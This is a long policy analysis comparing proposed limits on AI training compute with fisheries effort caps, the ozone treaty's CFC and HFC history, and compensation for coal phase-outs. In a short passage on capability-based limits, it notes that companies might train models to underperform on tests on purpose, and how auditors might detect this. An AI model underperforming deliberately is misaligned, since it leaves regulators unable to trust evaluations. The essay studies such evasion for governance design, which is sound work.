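If catching power doubles, permitted effort must halve just to keep the pressure on fish constant. In simulations of world fisheries, weak regulation combined with better technology kept profits up and catches temporarily steady while fish stocks shrank. Because fishing businesses watch profits and catches most closely, it was hard for them to see that the limit was failing.

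Managers who limit the catch itself avoid much of this, but scientists often judge fish stocks from the catch per day, so better boats can make a shrinking stock look healthy. Managers can also forbid the improvements. Hoyle mentions the Dutch herring fisheries of the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries, where the law prevented technical change and almost none occurred for more than 300 years. By 2012 the European Commission had accepted that tonnage and engine power fail to capture technical progress. It added that engine power is hard to measure, and only eleven member states had adopted a sampling plan to check it.

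### What to count in AI

Most proposed limits on AI resemble limits on tonnage or engine power more than limits on tonnes of CFC. They cap an input, and engineers keep getting more from each unit of it.

| Quantity | Ease of measuring | What it misses | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Easy; developers can calculate it in advance | Better algorithms; compute spent running the model | Split one run into several |
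| Total computing capacity | Easy for large sites | What the chips are doing | Small or hidden clusters |
| Data-centre power | Easiest; satellites can see large sites | Better chips; what the chips are doing | Many small sites |
| Share of compute spent on research | Needs auditors inside the company | Growth in the company's total compute | Relabel research; pad the total |
| Age of models used in research | Needs auditors inside the company | How strong the older models already are | Finish models early and store them |
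| Measured capability | Needs testers with access to unreleased models | Dangers that no test covers | Train models to underperform on the tests |
| Assessed risk | Rests on expert judgement | Whatever the assessors overlook | Lobby the assessors |

A limit on FLOP per run has the most support among people who want a hard ceiling. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, defend it because it is objective, because frontier training requires compute, and because regulators can act before a dangerous model exists. They prefer it to capability tests as a trigger, since a test can only find dangers that someone thought to test for. But "run" needs as careful a definition as the unit of fishing effort. Hoyle notes that if managers count days rather than casts, a crew that casts its nets more often each day gains fishing power without adding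 to its counted effort. Similarly, a developer could train for a while, stop, and continue under another name. It could also use a strong existing model to write training data for a new one, and the FLOP spent on writing that data might not be counted.

**Total capacity** already has a measure like weighted tonnes. Scher and colleagues' limit on unmonitored clusters, the equivalent of 16 H100s, adds up different chips by weighting each against one standard chip. The weights normally reflect processing speed. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that memory access speed and the connections between chips also affect how well a cluster can train a large model, but they consider these measures too complicated and variable for a trigger. If a limit counts only processing speed, a firm could buy chips that score low on it but do well on the other measures.

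Capacity limits also allow far more training than people might expect. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite proposals that would trigger scrutiny at 10^20 FLOP per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s. At full speed, a cluster of that size would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow, in under three hours. A cap on capacity therefore cannot replace a cap on runs unless the government also knows how the chips are being used.

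The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit the gigawatts of new data centres. Large sites are visible from space and give off unmistakable heat. The post accepts that the measure is coarse but argues that AI systems which improve their successors will need huge additions of capacity, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay. However, each gigawatt supports more computation every year. If new chips did 40 per cent more work per watt annually, the same number of gigawatts would support about twice as much computation after two years as operators replaced their equipment, and better algorithms would add to that gain. The limit would also apply equally to data centres that train frontier models and those that store photographs.

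**Shares of compute** have the same denominator problem the EPA faced. The AI Futures Project would leave 5 per cent of compute for improving models, but total compute is growing. A company that used half its compute for this work before the rule would at first use a tenth as much, but would be back to its original amount once its stock of chips had grown tenfold. A company could also enlarge the total cheaply, as the ethanol blenders did, for example by running almost free services for customers on old chips. An absolute ceiling on research compute, alongside the share, would prevent both problems.

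The group also allows for leakage in its estimates. It assumes that the 25 per cent of compute reserved for published safety research would improve models as much as another 5 per cent openly devoted to improving them. This would make the real allowance 10 per cent, double the nominal 5 per cent.

A limit on **measured capability** doesn't need correcting for better algorithms or chips, because it measures what they produce. The AI Futures Project suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many tests, and keeping some tests private so that companies cannot train for them. Companies might make their models fail on purpose, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested skill and by using AI to search company records for evidence. If a model is tested only after training, it may turn out stronger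 than anyone expected and already exceed the limit.

**Assessed risk** is the measure closest to the harm and the hardest to define. A limit on the chance of an AI takeover needs a definition of takeover. The AI Futures Project considers a late marker, such as a billion deaths, and an early one, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre. Governments would be unable to act by the time the late marker was reached. The early marker is more useful but vaguer, so two honest assessors could have different events in mind and report different risks.

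The best compromise is probably a hard cap on something countable, reset using capability tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both suggest versions of this. Auditors would enforce a number that companies could not dispute, and regulators would learn from the tests how quickly the cap was going out of date.

### How fast a FLOP cap must fall

The fisheries correction applies directly. If developers need only a fraction *r* of last year's compute to reach the same capability, a cap that holds capability still must follow

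cap after *t* years = starting cap × *r*^*t*

The best-known estimate of *r* comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) used models' scores at predicting text between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly fall, which is slightly faster than this central estimate.

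| Compute needed halves every | Cap must fall each year by | A cap of 10^24 FLOP after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 45% | 5 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 65% | 6 × 10^21 |
| 5 months | 81% | 2 × 10^20 |

A fleet manager facing efficiency gains of 2 per cent a year must halve the permitted effort every 35 years to keep effective effort constant. If AI training efficiency triples each year, a regulator would have to halve the cap about every eight months to keep the effective size of the largest run constant. A regulator who wanted to slow progress rather than stop it could lower the cap more gradually. If the parties want effective size to grow by half each year, the cap should halve annually, because 1.5 ÷ 3 is 0.5. A fixed cap would let effective size triple each year.

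A falling cap soon becomes hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at half their top speed. If the cap started at 10^24 FLOP and fell to offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, it would drop below that amount after about fifteen months. From then on, a small business could exceed the cap on equipment that nobody inspects, so the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink as well. This is a strong reason for the MIRI agreement's research restrictions, which, like the Dutch herring laws, target the efficiency improvements themselves.

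The calculation is rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. Predicting text is only part of what makes a model dangerous, and the estimate leaves out gains from extra thinking time or tools. Gains in large models may not carry over to small ones, in which case the cap could fall more slowly. The cap might also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test them. Automated AI research, which many supporters of a cap fear most, would speed up that discovery.

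The slowest and fastest rates in the table give caps that differ about two-hundredfold after five years, so a treaty should not fix the whole path in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel revise the threshold, lowering it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. Regulators could gather this evidence from the runs they permit. If models trained just under the cap keep improving, the cap is too loose. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament, though those thresholds trigger extra duties, not a ban. Quick revision matters more here than in the ozone treaty, where a change can take a year to negotiate and become binding with little harm.

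### Choosing the baseline

A limit stated as a percentage needs a baseline, and anyone who knows the baseline years in advance has a reason to inflate the baseline. Developing countries' limits on HFCs, the warming refrigerants, show how large the gain can be. In 2016 the parties agreed that most of these countries would measure their cuts from average consumption in 2020–22, plus an allowance for older refrigerants. Suppose a country consumed 10 extra tonnes, weighted by warming effect, in each of those three years. Its limit would rise by 10 tonnes a year at first and by less as the schedule tightened. By the end of 2044, the 30 extra tonnes would have allowed it to consume another 164.

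A baseline can be inflated without fraud. The treaty's formula includes gas that nobody has used yet, so importers could stockpile it during the baseline years and sell it later. A factory could also run old equipment harder or postpone a planned saving. Outright over-reporting is also possible.

The simplest defence against firms raising output to get a larger allowance is to use a baseline period that has already passed. Countries signed the ozone treaty in September 1987 and chose 1986 as the baseline, when few firms could have known that their output would later affect their allowances. For HFCs, richer countries agreed in 2016 to use the average of 2011 to 2013, which also keeps one unusual year from distorting the baseline. Past output can still be misreported, and the treaty accepts "best possible estimates" where a country lacks data.

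Using past years as the baseline would have disadvantaged poor countries that had barely begun to use the chemicals, which is presumably why the parties gave them later baseline years. Later years can tempt a country to increase its use beforehand to get a higher limit. For CFCs and halons, the treaty limited this temptation by setting a developing country's baseline at its average for 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever is lower.

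Some countries had also started or contracted for factories before the treaty opened for signature. They could add the output of those plants to their 1986 figure if national legislation had provided for the plants before 1987, the plants were finished by the end of 1990, and the addition did not take the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person.

All these choices are harder for AI because the quantity to be limited grows so quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that the compute used to train leading models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a baseline from one year earlier would immediately cut the largest permitted run by 78 per cent, and one from two years earlier would cut it by 95 per cent. A future baseline would be worse, since every company would rush to train its largest model and buy as many chips as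 it could before that date.

Training runs should have one absolute limit for everyone, as Scher and colleagues propose, instead of a percentage cut, so that companies have no baseline to inflate. A common ceiling mostly burdens the leaders, who also have the most power to refuse it. The nine-month lag has an implicit baseline, because a company that expected the rule could hurry to finish a strong model beforehand and would be free to use it in research nine months later.

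A limit on chips or data centres probably needs a baseline, because companies and countries start from very different positions. A baseline date before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026 would reward any buying prompted by talk of limits less than a later date would. Data centres under construction would need a clause like the one for half-built chemical plants, with a cutoff date for contracts, a completion deadline and a ceiling on the total. Negotiators could check companies' claims against chip makers' sales records, which the buyers do not control.

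## Finding substitutes that producers will accept

Firms resist a limit less when they have something else to sell. This only partly explains the success of the ozone treaty, though many people cite it as the reason. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-depleting gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, eventually had substitutes to sell, but nobody had a finished replacement for the main uses of CFCs when governments signed the treaty in 1987. One family of gases that firms then developed caused a new problem, which governments did not agree to limit until 2016.

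### How DuPont came to support limits

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone. DuPont, the American company with almost a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat, but meanwhile lobbied for delay. Its customers acted sooner, with Johnson Wax, a large consumer-goods company, announcing in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its spray cans and other brands following. Richard Benedick, who later led the American treaty negotiators, recalled that the domestic market for CFC sprays collapsed before the government regulated it. The federal ban on CFCs in aerosols began on 15 October 1978, according to EPA's *Ozone Depletion*.

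DuPont learned from the ban how much a rule that applied only to American firms could cost it. European governments refused to adopt a similar ban, so European firms kept selling CFCs for spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market. Their plants had spare capacity, and the real price of CFCs did not rise for more than a decade.

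By the mid-1980s another US-only rule looked likely. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA and won a settlement requiring the agency to decide by 1986 whether to limit domestic CFC production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* says this gave the Reagan administration a reason to want a treaty, since otherwise only US companies would have to stop using CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried.

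In September 1986 DuPont said that limiting CFC emissions worldwide would be prudent, and it endorsed a treaty to do so. The company thought it could bring substitutes to market in volume in about five years, but only with incentives that neither customers nor regulators had yet provided.

The incentive was missing mainly because of price. DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs, and no refrigerator maker would pay that while the cheap gas remained legal. Once the cheap gas was gone, customers would hardly notice the higher price, because the refrigerant is a small part of what a refrigerator costs. Each replacement also required difficult chemical engineering and an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could compete. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont backed regulation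 because it expected an advantage in this new market.

DuPont still wanted a slow transition. It preferred 20 to 30 years when the EPA wanted ten, and it argued for a freeze rather than the treaty's 50 per cent cut. In early 1988 three senators asked the company to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused. An international scientific panel then reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that three weeks after the refusal, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

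A DuPont official testified that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. That may be true, but the company had largely settled the matter in 1986. One vice-president also pressed to announce before a competitor could take the credit.

Producers could also afford to give up CFCs. At Hoechst, the largest German producer, CFCs brought in only 0.5 per cent of an annual turnover of about 40 billion marks, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. CFCs were probably also a small part of DuPont's sales. The Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year. If that was the world total, a company with a quarter of it sold roughly $700 million worth, and DuPont also sold nylon, Lycra and many other products.

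The EPA projected that the treaty would earn the five US producers about $7 billion in extra profits by making CFCs scarce, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. The agency considered charging the producers fees or auctioning production rights, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported, and in 1990 Congress taxed part of the extra profits.

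### Did the treaty or the substitutes come first?

Some writers argue that substitutes made the treaty possible. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that DuPont identified the gas HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The company also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after the signing.

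Ted Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the treaty, argues the reverse. In a reply printed in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that the crucial advances all came after governments had agreed on the 50 per cent cut, and that the threat of the cut motivated those advances. A response reproduced in *Lost in ozone again* (2011) calls this "way overstated" and cites the same patents.

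| Date | Limits on CFCs | Work on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–80 | US aerosol ban; EPA proposes wider limits | DuPont identifies HFC-134a and patents a process; spends about $70 million on research in the late 1970s |
| Early 1980s | The threat recedes | DuPont stops funding the research |
| 1986 | Pressure for a treaty returns | DuPont restarts the research; estimates five years |
| September 1987 | Treaty signed, with a 50% cut | No proven replacement in any major use |
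| March 1988 | DuPont announces its exit | Replacements for refrigeration at least five years away |
| 1988–89 | Support grows for a full phase-out | DuPont spends over $30 million, then over $45 million |
| June 1990 | Parties agree to end CFCs by 2000 | DuPont plans to sell HFC-134a by the end of the year |

The patents show that chemists knew what to try, but not that anyone had a usable refrigerant. When DuPont announced its exit, HFC-134a still had to pass years of safety tests, and a promising replacement for an electronics solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

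The best evidence for Parson's account is that DuPont stopped and restarted its research as the threat of regulation fell and rose, while the basic chemistry stayed the same. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". But this is one company's history, and in the early 1980s scientists also cut their estimates of future ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent. That may have weakened DuPont's interest in substitutes directly, as well as easing the political pressure.

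Still, having known candidate substitutes helped. At an EPA workshop in mid-1986, DuPont repeated its 1979 statement that alternatives were possible but would cost at least twice as much and take about ten years to develop. In 1979 most people had taken this to mean that replacing CFCs was hardly feasible, but in 1986, encouraged by environmentalists and EPA officials, they concluded that several years of effort and a higher price would probably be enough. Parson thinks this change in view helped the negotiations a little. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted by Dialogue Earth, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which there could be no substitutes without regulation, but many people would not have accepted regulation without "the promise of substitutes".

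The dates support a version of Parson's view. Firms developed the substitutes because they expected a treaty, but they worked from a list of candidates that already existed. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Parson traces the story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper based on interviews at ICI, its British rival. Maxwell apparently co-wrote that paper, yet the 1997 article with Briscoe describes only "limited" progress on substitutes before the treaty. A drafter may therefore need only a plausible candidate to begin with, provided the limit is credible enough to make firms pay to develop it.

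Producers also misjudged which substitutes customers would adopt. They had warned that CFC-113, the solvent used to clean circuit boards, would be the hardest to replace. Electronics firms found other cleaners or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning, and world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business as a result. European spray-can makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's replacements. Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers, who worked closely with the chemical companies, mostly waited for those replacements, and the sector's use of ozone-depleting gases rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. An agreement that limits the harmful product and lets customers choose the replacement is therefore likely to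 work faster than one built around the producers' plans.

### Substitutes that do harm of their own

The chemical industry first promoted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are closely related to CFCs but destroy much less ozone. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that makers of foam food containers agreed in April 1988 to switch to an HCFC that cut ozone damage by 95 per cent. HFCs looked better still because they contain none of the chlorine that attacks ozone. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that the most common HCFC might soon be unacceptable, and others were concerned that HFCs would warm the climate. Falkner writes that firms and officials wanted replacements on the market quickly and largely ignored the possibility that governments would later regulate HCFCs and HFCs.

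The switch was still an improvement. By the treaty's figures, a tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about an eighth as much as a tonne of CFC-12. But in 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year, fast enough to double every five to seven years. It was rising mainly because HFCs were replacing the gases that the ozone treaty was phasing out. The treaty's secretariat projected that without new limits, annual HFC emissions would almost triple between 2020 and 2050, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 4.26 billion.

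Official approval made HFCs harder to withdraw. The EPA had listed them as safe substitutes for years, and manufacturers of car air conditioners, refrigerators and foams had adopted them. In 2015, JD Supra notes, the agency moved some HFCs to the prohibited list as part of its climate policy, but a federal appeals court later rejected the move.

Governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, after seven years of negotiation. Richer countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and developing countries have until the mid-2040s to cut by 80 or 85 per cent. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified it and that almost all parties have met their first targets. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

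A single year of decline is an early result, and the figure covers supply, so it excludes leaks from equipment already in use. Consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, just after the baseline years ended for most of them. The fall could reflect firms preparing for the first limits in 2024, or importers using up gas they had stockpiled while buying it still raised their country's allowance. Some uses, such as medical inhalers and fire suppression in aircraft, still lack fully satisfactory alternatives.

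About three decades passed between the first warnings and a peak in HFC use. An agreement could shorten that delay by approving substitutes for a limited period, setting a date to review each one, and capping their growth from the start. Firms would invest less in a substitute they might soon lose, as DuPont argued in 1990 when it opposed restricting HCFCs. The limits still seem worthwhile when a substitute is closely related to the product it replaces, because it is more likely to share some of that product's dangers.

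### Was the ozone problem unusually easy?

Many people regard the ozone treaty as a poor model because it dealt with an easy problem. Replying to Dlal's praise of the treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter said that the industry was concentrated, had few factories and could easily switch to substitutes, and named AI among the problems that are much harder. Jehn adds that CFCs were one product among many for the companies that made them, whereas a fossil-fuel company without fossil fuels has little left. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) emphasises that rich northern countries were themselves at risk from ozone depletion, and began to cut the chemicals responsible even before the treaty required it. They have less self-interest in cutting greenhouse gases, since the worst effects will probably fall on poorer countries closer to the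 equator.

Benedick recalls that during the negotiations hardly anyone believed governments would agree to strong controls. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. But in October 1991 the company brought its own exit forward to 1996, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* found that many American industries gave up CFCs sooner or more cheaply than expected.

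Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) argues that firms changed course once they believed the chemicals would disappear. Temporary exemptions for essential uses, reviewed by technical experts, then kept the treaty from requiring the impossible. On this account, easy substitution was a result of the treaty rather than an advantage it started with.

That reply deals with the chemistry, but other advantages did exist beforehand. The industry was small, its margins were thin, CFCs were a minor business for the big producers, and the largest of them expected to profit from the change. Phase-outs under the treaty were slower where opposition was better organised. Methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers use to sterilise soil, was fairly easy to replace, but American growers persuaded governments to grant exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant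 market disruption". This vague test delayed the phase-out by several years.

Frontier AI shares only some of these advantages. Another commenter on the forum was right that the industry is concentrated, but wrong that it is concentrated in a single country. Jehn's point about a company's other products applies to some AI companies but not others. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they resemble DuPont, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI and are closer to the fossil-fuel companies. Jehn's reasoning implies that OpenAI and Anthropic should resist limits hardest. But so far, both have endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Meta's chief executive has opposed a coordinated slowdown. Endorsing a statement that sets no limit commits a company to little, however, and a binding proposal could change these positions.

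### What could replace frontier training

DuPont gave up an old product with thin margins and kept the right to compete over new, more expensive ones. Most of the AI proposals instead restrict the new products, so any substitute has to make up for the loss of that right.

The simplest substitute is to sell more of what already exists, as AI Futures Project's 70 per cent minimum for outside customers would require. The table is based on an imaginary company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, divides it equally between customers and research, and earns $1.80 for each dollar of compute that serves customers. Wages and other costs are left out.

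| $ billion a year | Before the rule | Under the rule, same prices | Under the rule, prices 30% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute serving customers | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Revenue | 90 | 126 | 88 |
| Cost of all compute | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Surplus or loss | −10 | +26 | −12 |

The company earns more than before as long as its prices fall by less than about 29 per cent. Prices would probably fall somewhat, because every company would be offering more compute at once. How far they fell would depend on how much more compute customers wanted to buy.

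A common rule would also help companies by letting them sell each model for longer. They now have to replace a model quickly because a competitor's better one will take its customers. If every American company slowed down, each could spread the cost of training over more sales. Chinese firms would limit this benefit as they caught up.

Selling narrower systems, built for tasks such as discovering drugs or driving cars, would be closer to what DuPont did, because these are new products that a company could charge for. But customers value general models largely because one model can do many jobs, so a company might need dozens of narrow ones to earn as much. Narrow systems can also be dangerous. One that only writes software could speed up AI research, which most of the proposals aim to slow, and one that designs proteins might help someone design a toxin.

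Safety research cannot replace the lost income, because few outsiders buy it. AI Futures Project would let companies donate the required compute to outside safety nonprofits, which shows that the requirement works much like a tax. Still, customers might pay for better monitoring of the AI systems they use, and the research might supply the evidence that regulators need before they raise a limit. If the agreement rewarded good safety research with higher limits, companies would have a commercial reason to do it.

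The closest equivalent to an HFC would be a frontier model built by a safer and more expensive method. AI Futures Project suggests that a ceiling on risk would let companies agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. For example, they might forbid long chains of AI reasoning that people cannot read, or use more compute to monitor for misbehaviour. Today a company that did this alone would lose customers to cheaper competitors, just as a refrigerant at five times the price could not compete with CFCs while they were legal. A rule that bound all companies would remove that disadvantage.

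Chemists could measure how much ozone a new gas destroyed and test whether it poisoned rats, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether one way of building advanced AI is safer than another. Until such tests exist, a company could present almost any model as the safe substitute, and regulators could repeat the mistake they made with HFCs.

Growing sales of existing models could also cause harm, because more people would use them, including people with bad intentions. And safety research often makes models more capable. A drafter should therefore set a review date for these activities too.

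### The value of being ahead

People bought refrigerants to keep food cold, and any gas that did this would do. The American military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, had required CFC solvents in its contracts because it wanted clean circuit boards. It gained nothing from using more solvent than the Soviet Union did.

Companies and governments want AI partly for what it does and partly for the advantage of having a better model than their rivals. A company with the best model can attract customers, investors and researchers. A government may hope for an edge in espionage, cyberattack or weapons. Substitutes can provide useful services, but a substitute that everyone has gives nobody a lead. DuPont could still hope to lead after giving up its position as the largest maker of CFCs, because it had a good chance of winning what its spokeswoman called "a very hot competitive race" to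 sell the alternatives.

The valuations of AI companies reflect the same hope. An investor who wants a 10 per cent annual return from steady profits will pay ten times those profits, so the $2 trillion valuation envisaged in Anthropic's leaked prospectus would require profits of $200 billion a year, or $100 billion at a 5 per cent return. No AI developer makes close to that from its current models. Some of the growth could come from new customers for models of today's strength, which a limit would still allow. Much of the rest probably depends on future models. CFC producers, by contrast, expected their sales to grow by only a few per cent a year.

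The rules can preserve some of a leader's advantage. Letting every company use the same percentage of its compute favours the one with the most chips, whereas a common ceiling on capability lets followers catch up. Leaders should therefore prefer percentage shares and followers a ceiling, so negotiations over the rule are also about who stays ahead.

Slowing down might even help a government stay ahead. AI Futures Project thinks a country that paced its development while improving its security against spies could end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability. This should appeal to a government that wants a moderate, durable lead, but it offers little to one that thinks the first country to build superintelligence will win a permanent advantage.

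Much of the race may come from fear of falling behind rather than a wish to win. A limit that binds every rival, with inspections they all trust, addresses that fear but offers nothing to a company or government that expects to win. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone, which suggests that many of them are strongly motivated by this fear. But fear of being overtaken cannot explain why Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, since Meta's rivals would slow down too. He may have doubts about the danger or about government control.

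## Compensating those who lose

DuPont could sell a new refrigerant in place of the old one, but coal miners have no substitute to sell when coal is phased down. Governments have often paid people in this position, partly out of fairness and partly because those people might otherwise block the phase-down. Some of these payments have made the original problem worse.

### What governments have promised for coal

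The most complete count is by Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (2024). They found that 43 countries had promised to end coal power by a stated date. Of these, 23 had a publicly funded policy for compensating workers, companies, regions or governments, as did South Africa, which had no dated pledge. The researchers could estimate the value of 21 of the policies, which totaled about $209 billion, with a range of $163 billion to $258 billion.

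Germany, Indonesia, Vietnam, Poland and South Korea account for about nine-tenths of the planned compensation, and much of it is not firmly committed. Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa signed agreements with groups of rich countries. Nacke and colleagues value these agreements at $107 billion, assuming that support for Indonesia and Vietnam continues until they stop using coal. Donors had committed only $25 billion, and counting just that sum would lower the world total to about $127 billion.

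The money from these agreements goes to national governments, which have not yet settled how to divide it. Most of the rest goes to public bodies as well:

- Regional authorities receive about $66 billion for economic development.
- Mining and power companies receive about $23 billion, in six countries.
- Renewable energy and related infrastructure receive about $14 billion.
- Workers receive about $6 billion in unemployment benefits and retraining, in only four countries. Regional authorities may spend some of their share on workers too.

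Yearly compensation, including foreign money, ranges from 0.001 to 0.6 per cent of a country's GDP, but countries never fund more than 0.1 per cent themselves. Nacke and colleagues suggest that countries may be unable to pay much more than that without foreign money. Foreign money is also limited. If China and India closed their coal plants fast enough to meet the Paris climate targets and paid compensation at the same rate as other countries, the total would be $2.4 trillion to $3.2 trillion, and the yearly cost would roughly equal all the world's development aid.

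The paper's title calls compensation "necessary", which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Every country with a large coal fleet and a fairly ambitious pledge has a compensation policy, and the sums rise with the emissions avoided, at about $37.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. But rich governments can more easily afford both ambitious pledges and generous payments. Most of the closures have not happened yet, so the figures show what governments expect agreement to cost, not whether payment works.

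Britain phased out coal power without compensating plant owners. From 2013 it added its own charge to the European carbon price, which made coal uncompetitive. In *Coal Phase-Out in Germany*, Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues (2022) attribute this partly to British utilities, unions and energy-intensive industries being much weaker than those in Germany.

### How Germany paid its power companies

Most of Germany's compensation money, about €40 billion by 2038, goes to the coal regions for transport, broadband, research institutes and early retirement. The government paid the power companies separately, using two methods.

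Germany held auctions for plants burning hard coal. Each owner submitted a sealed bid naming the price per megawatt at which it would stop burning coal. The regulator ranked the bids by cost per tonne of carbon dioxide and paid each winner what it had asked. The highest permitted bid fell from €165,000 per megawatt in 2020 to €89,000 in 2023. From the fifth round, if owners offered too little capacity, the regulator could order the oldest plants to stop burning coal without compensation.

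The first round attracted more bids than the government needed. *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020), from the federal network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists eleven successful bids covering 4,788 megawatts. They cost about €317 million, or roughly €66,000 per megawatt on average. Interest later fell, and the last round drew bids for only about half of the 542 megawatts on offer. The regulator then ordered a plant of nearly 780 megawatts to stop, without compensation. According to the regulator's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023), the seven rounds bought out 41 plants with about 10.7 gigawatts of capacity, and three more closed by order.

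Germany negotiated over lignite, a low-grade coal that companies burn next to the mine because it is not worth transporting. The government agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), which approved the RWE payment under EU subsidy rules, gives Germany's reasons for not holding an auction. The closing dates had to fit the planning of large open mines, and the two companies, which owned 90 per cent of lignite capacity, were too few for real competition.

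| | Hard coal, first five auctions | Lignite, contract with RWE |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | About €700 million | €2.6 billion |
| Capacity | About 10 gigawatts | About 8.8 gigawatts |
| Payment per megawatt | About €70,000 | About €295,000 |

The auction figures come from a study summarised in Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). The comparison is crude, because lignite plants were cheaper to run and closing them early also cut short the life of RWE's mines. Still, *The economics of coal phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) would lead one to expect a fourfold difference. An owner knows what closing a plant will cost it and the government does not, so the owner can exaggerate in private talks. In an auction, an owner who exaggerates may lose to a rival and then have to close without compensation.

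Srivastav and Zaehringer warn that auctions do not work where a few companies own most of the plants. Frontier AI is just as concentrated. If a government asked the leading developers to bid for payments to give up training runs, each could guess the others' bids, and the government would probably end up negotiating, as Germany did over lignite.

### Paying before the cut or after it

The United States paid tobacco farmers while it withdrew their protection. From 1938, only holders of a federal quota could sell tobacco at the supported price. Congress abolished the quotas in 2004 and spread payments over the next ten years. McDowall puts the payments to growers at about $3 billion, while other accounts of the programme put the total at nearly $10 billion.

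Many owners of tobacco quotas did not farm and rented their quotas to growers. The Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004 paid owners $7 for each pound of quota and growers up to $3 a pound. Owners who also grew tobacco received both payments. The payments totalled about $9.6 billion, and the growers' three-tenths share comes to about $2.9 billion.

The money for the buyout came from a levy on cigarette makers and importers, not from general taxes. Congress bought back a privilege it had created but did not require anyone to stop growing tobacco, so farmers who wanted to compete without the privilege could carry on.

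The prospect of help had changed the politics before the law passed. In a 1985 internal document, the cigarette company Philip Morris called growers the "backbone" of the tobacco lobby. Yet in a survey McDowall cites, 73 per cent of tobacco farmers said they would support higher cigarette taxes if the money helped them move out of tobacco. Some farmers campaigned alongside anti-smoking groups. Kentucky, a major producer, also used money from a 1998 legal settlement with the cigarette companies to help farms diversify.

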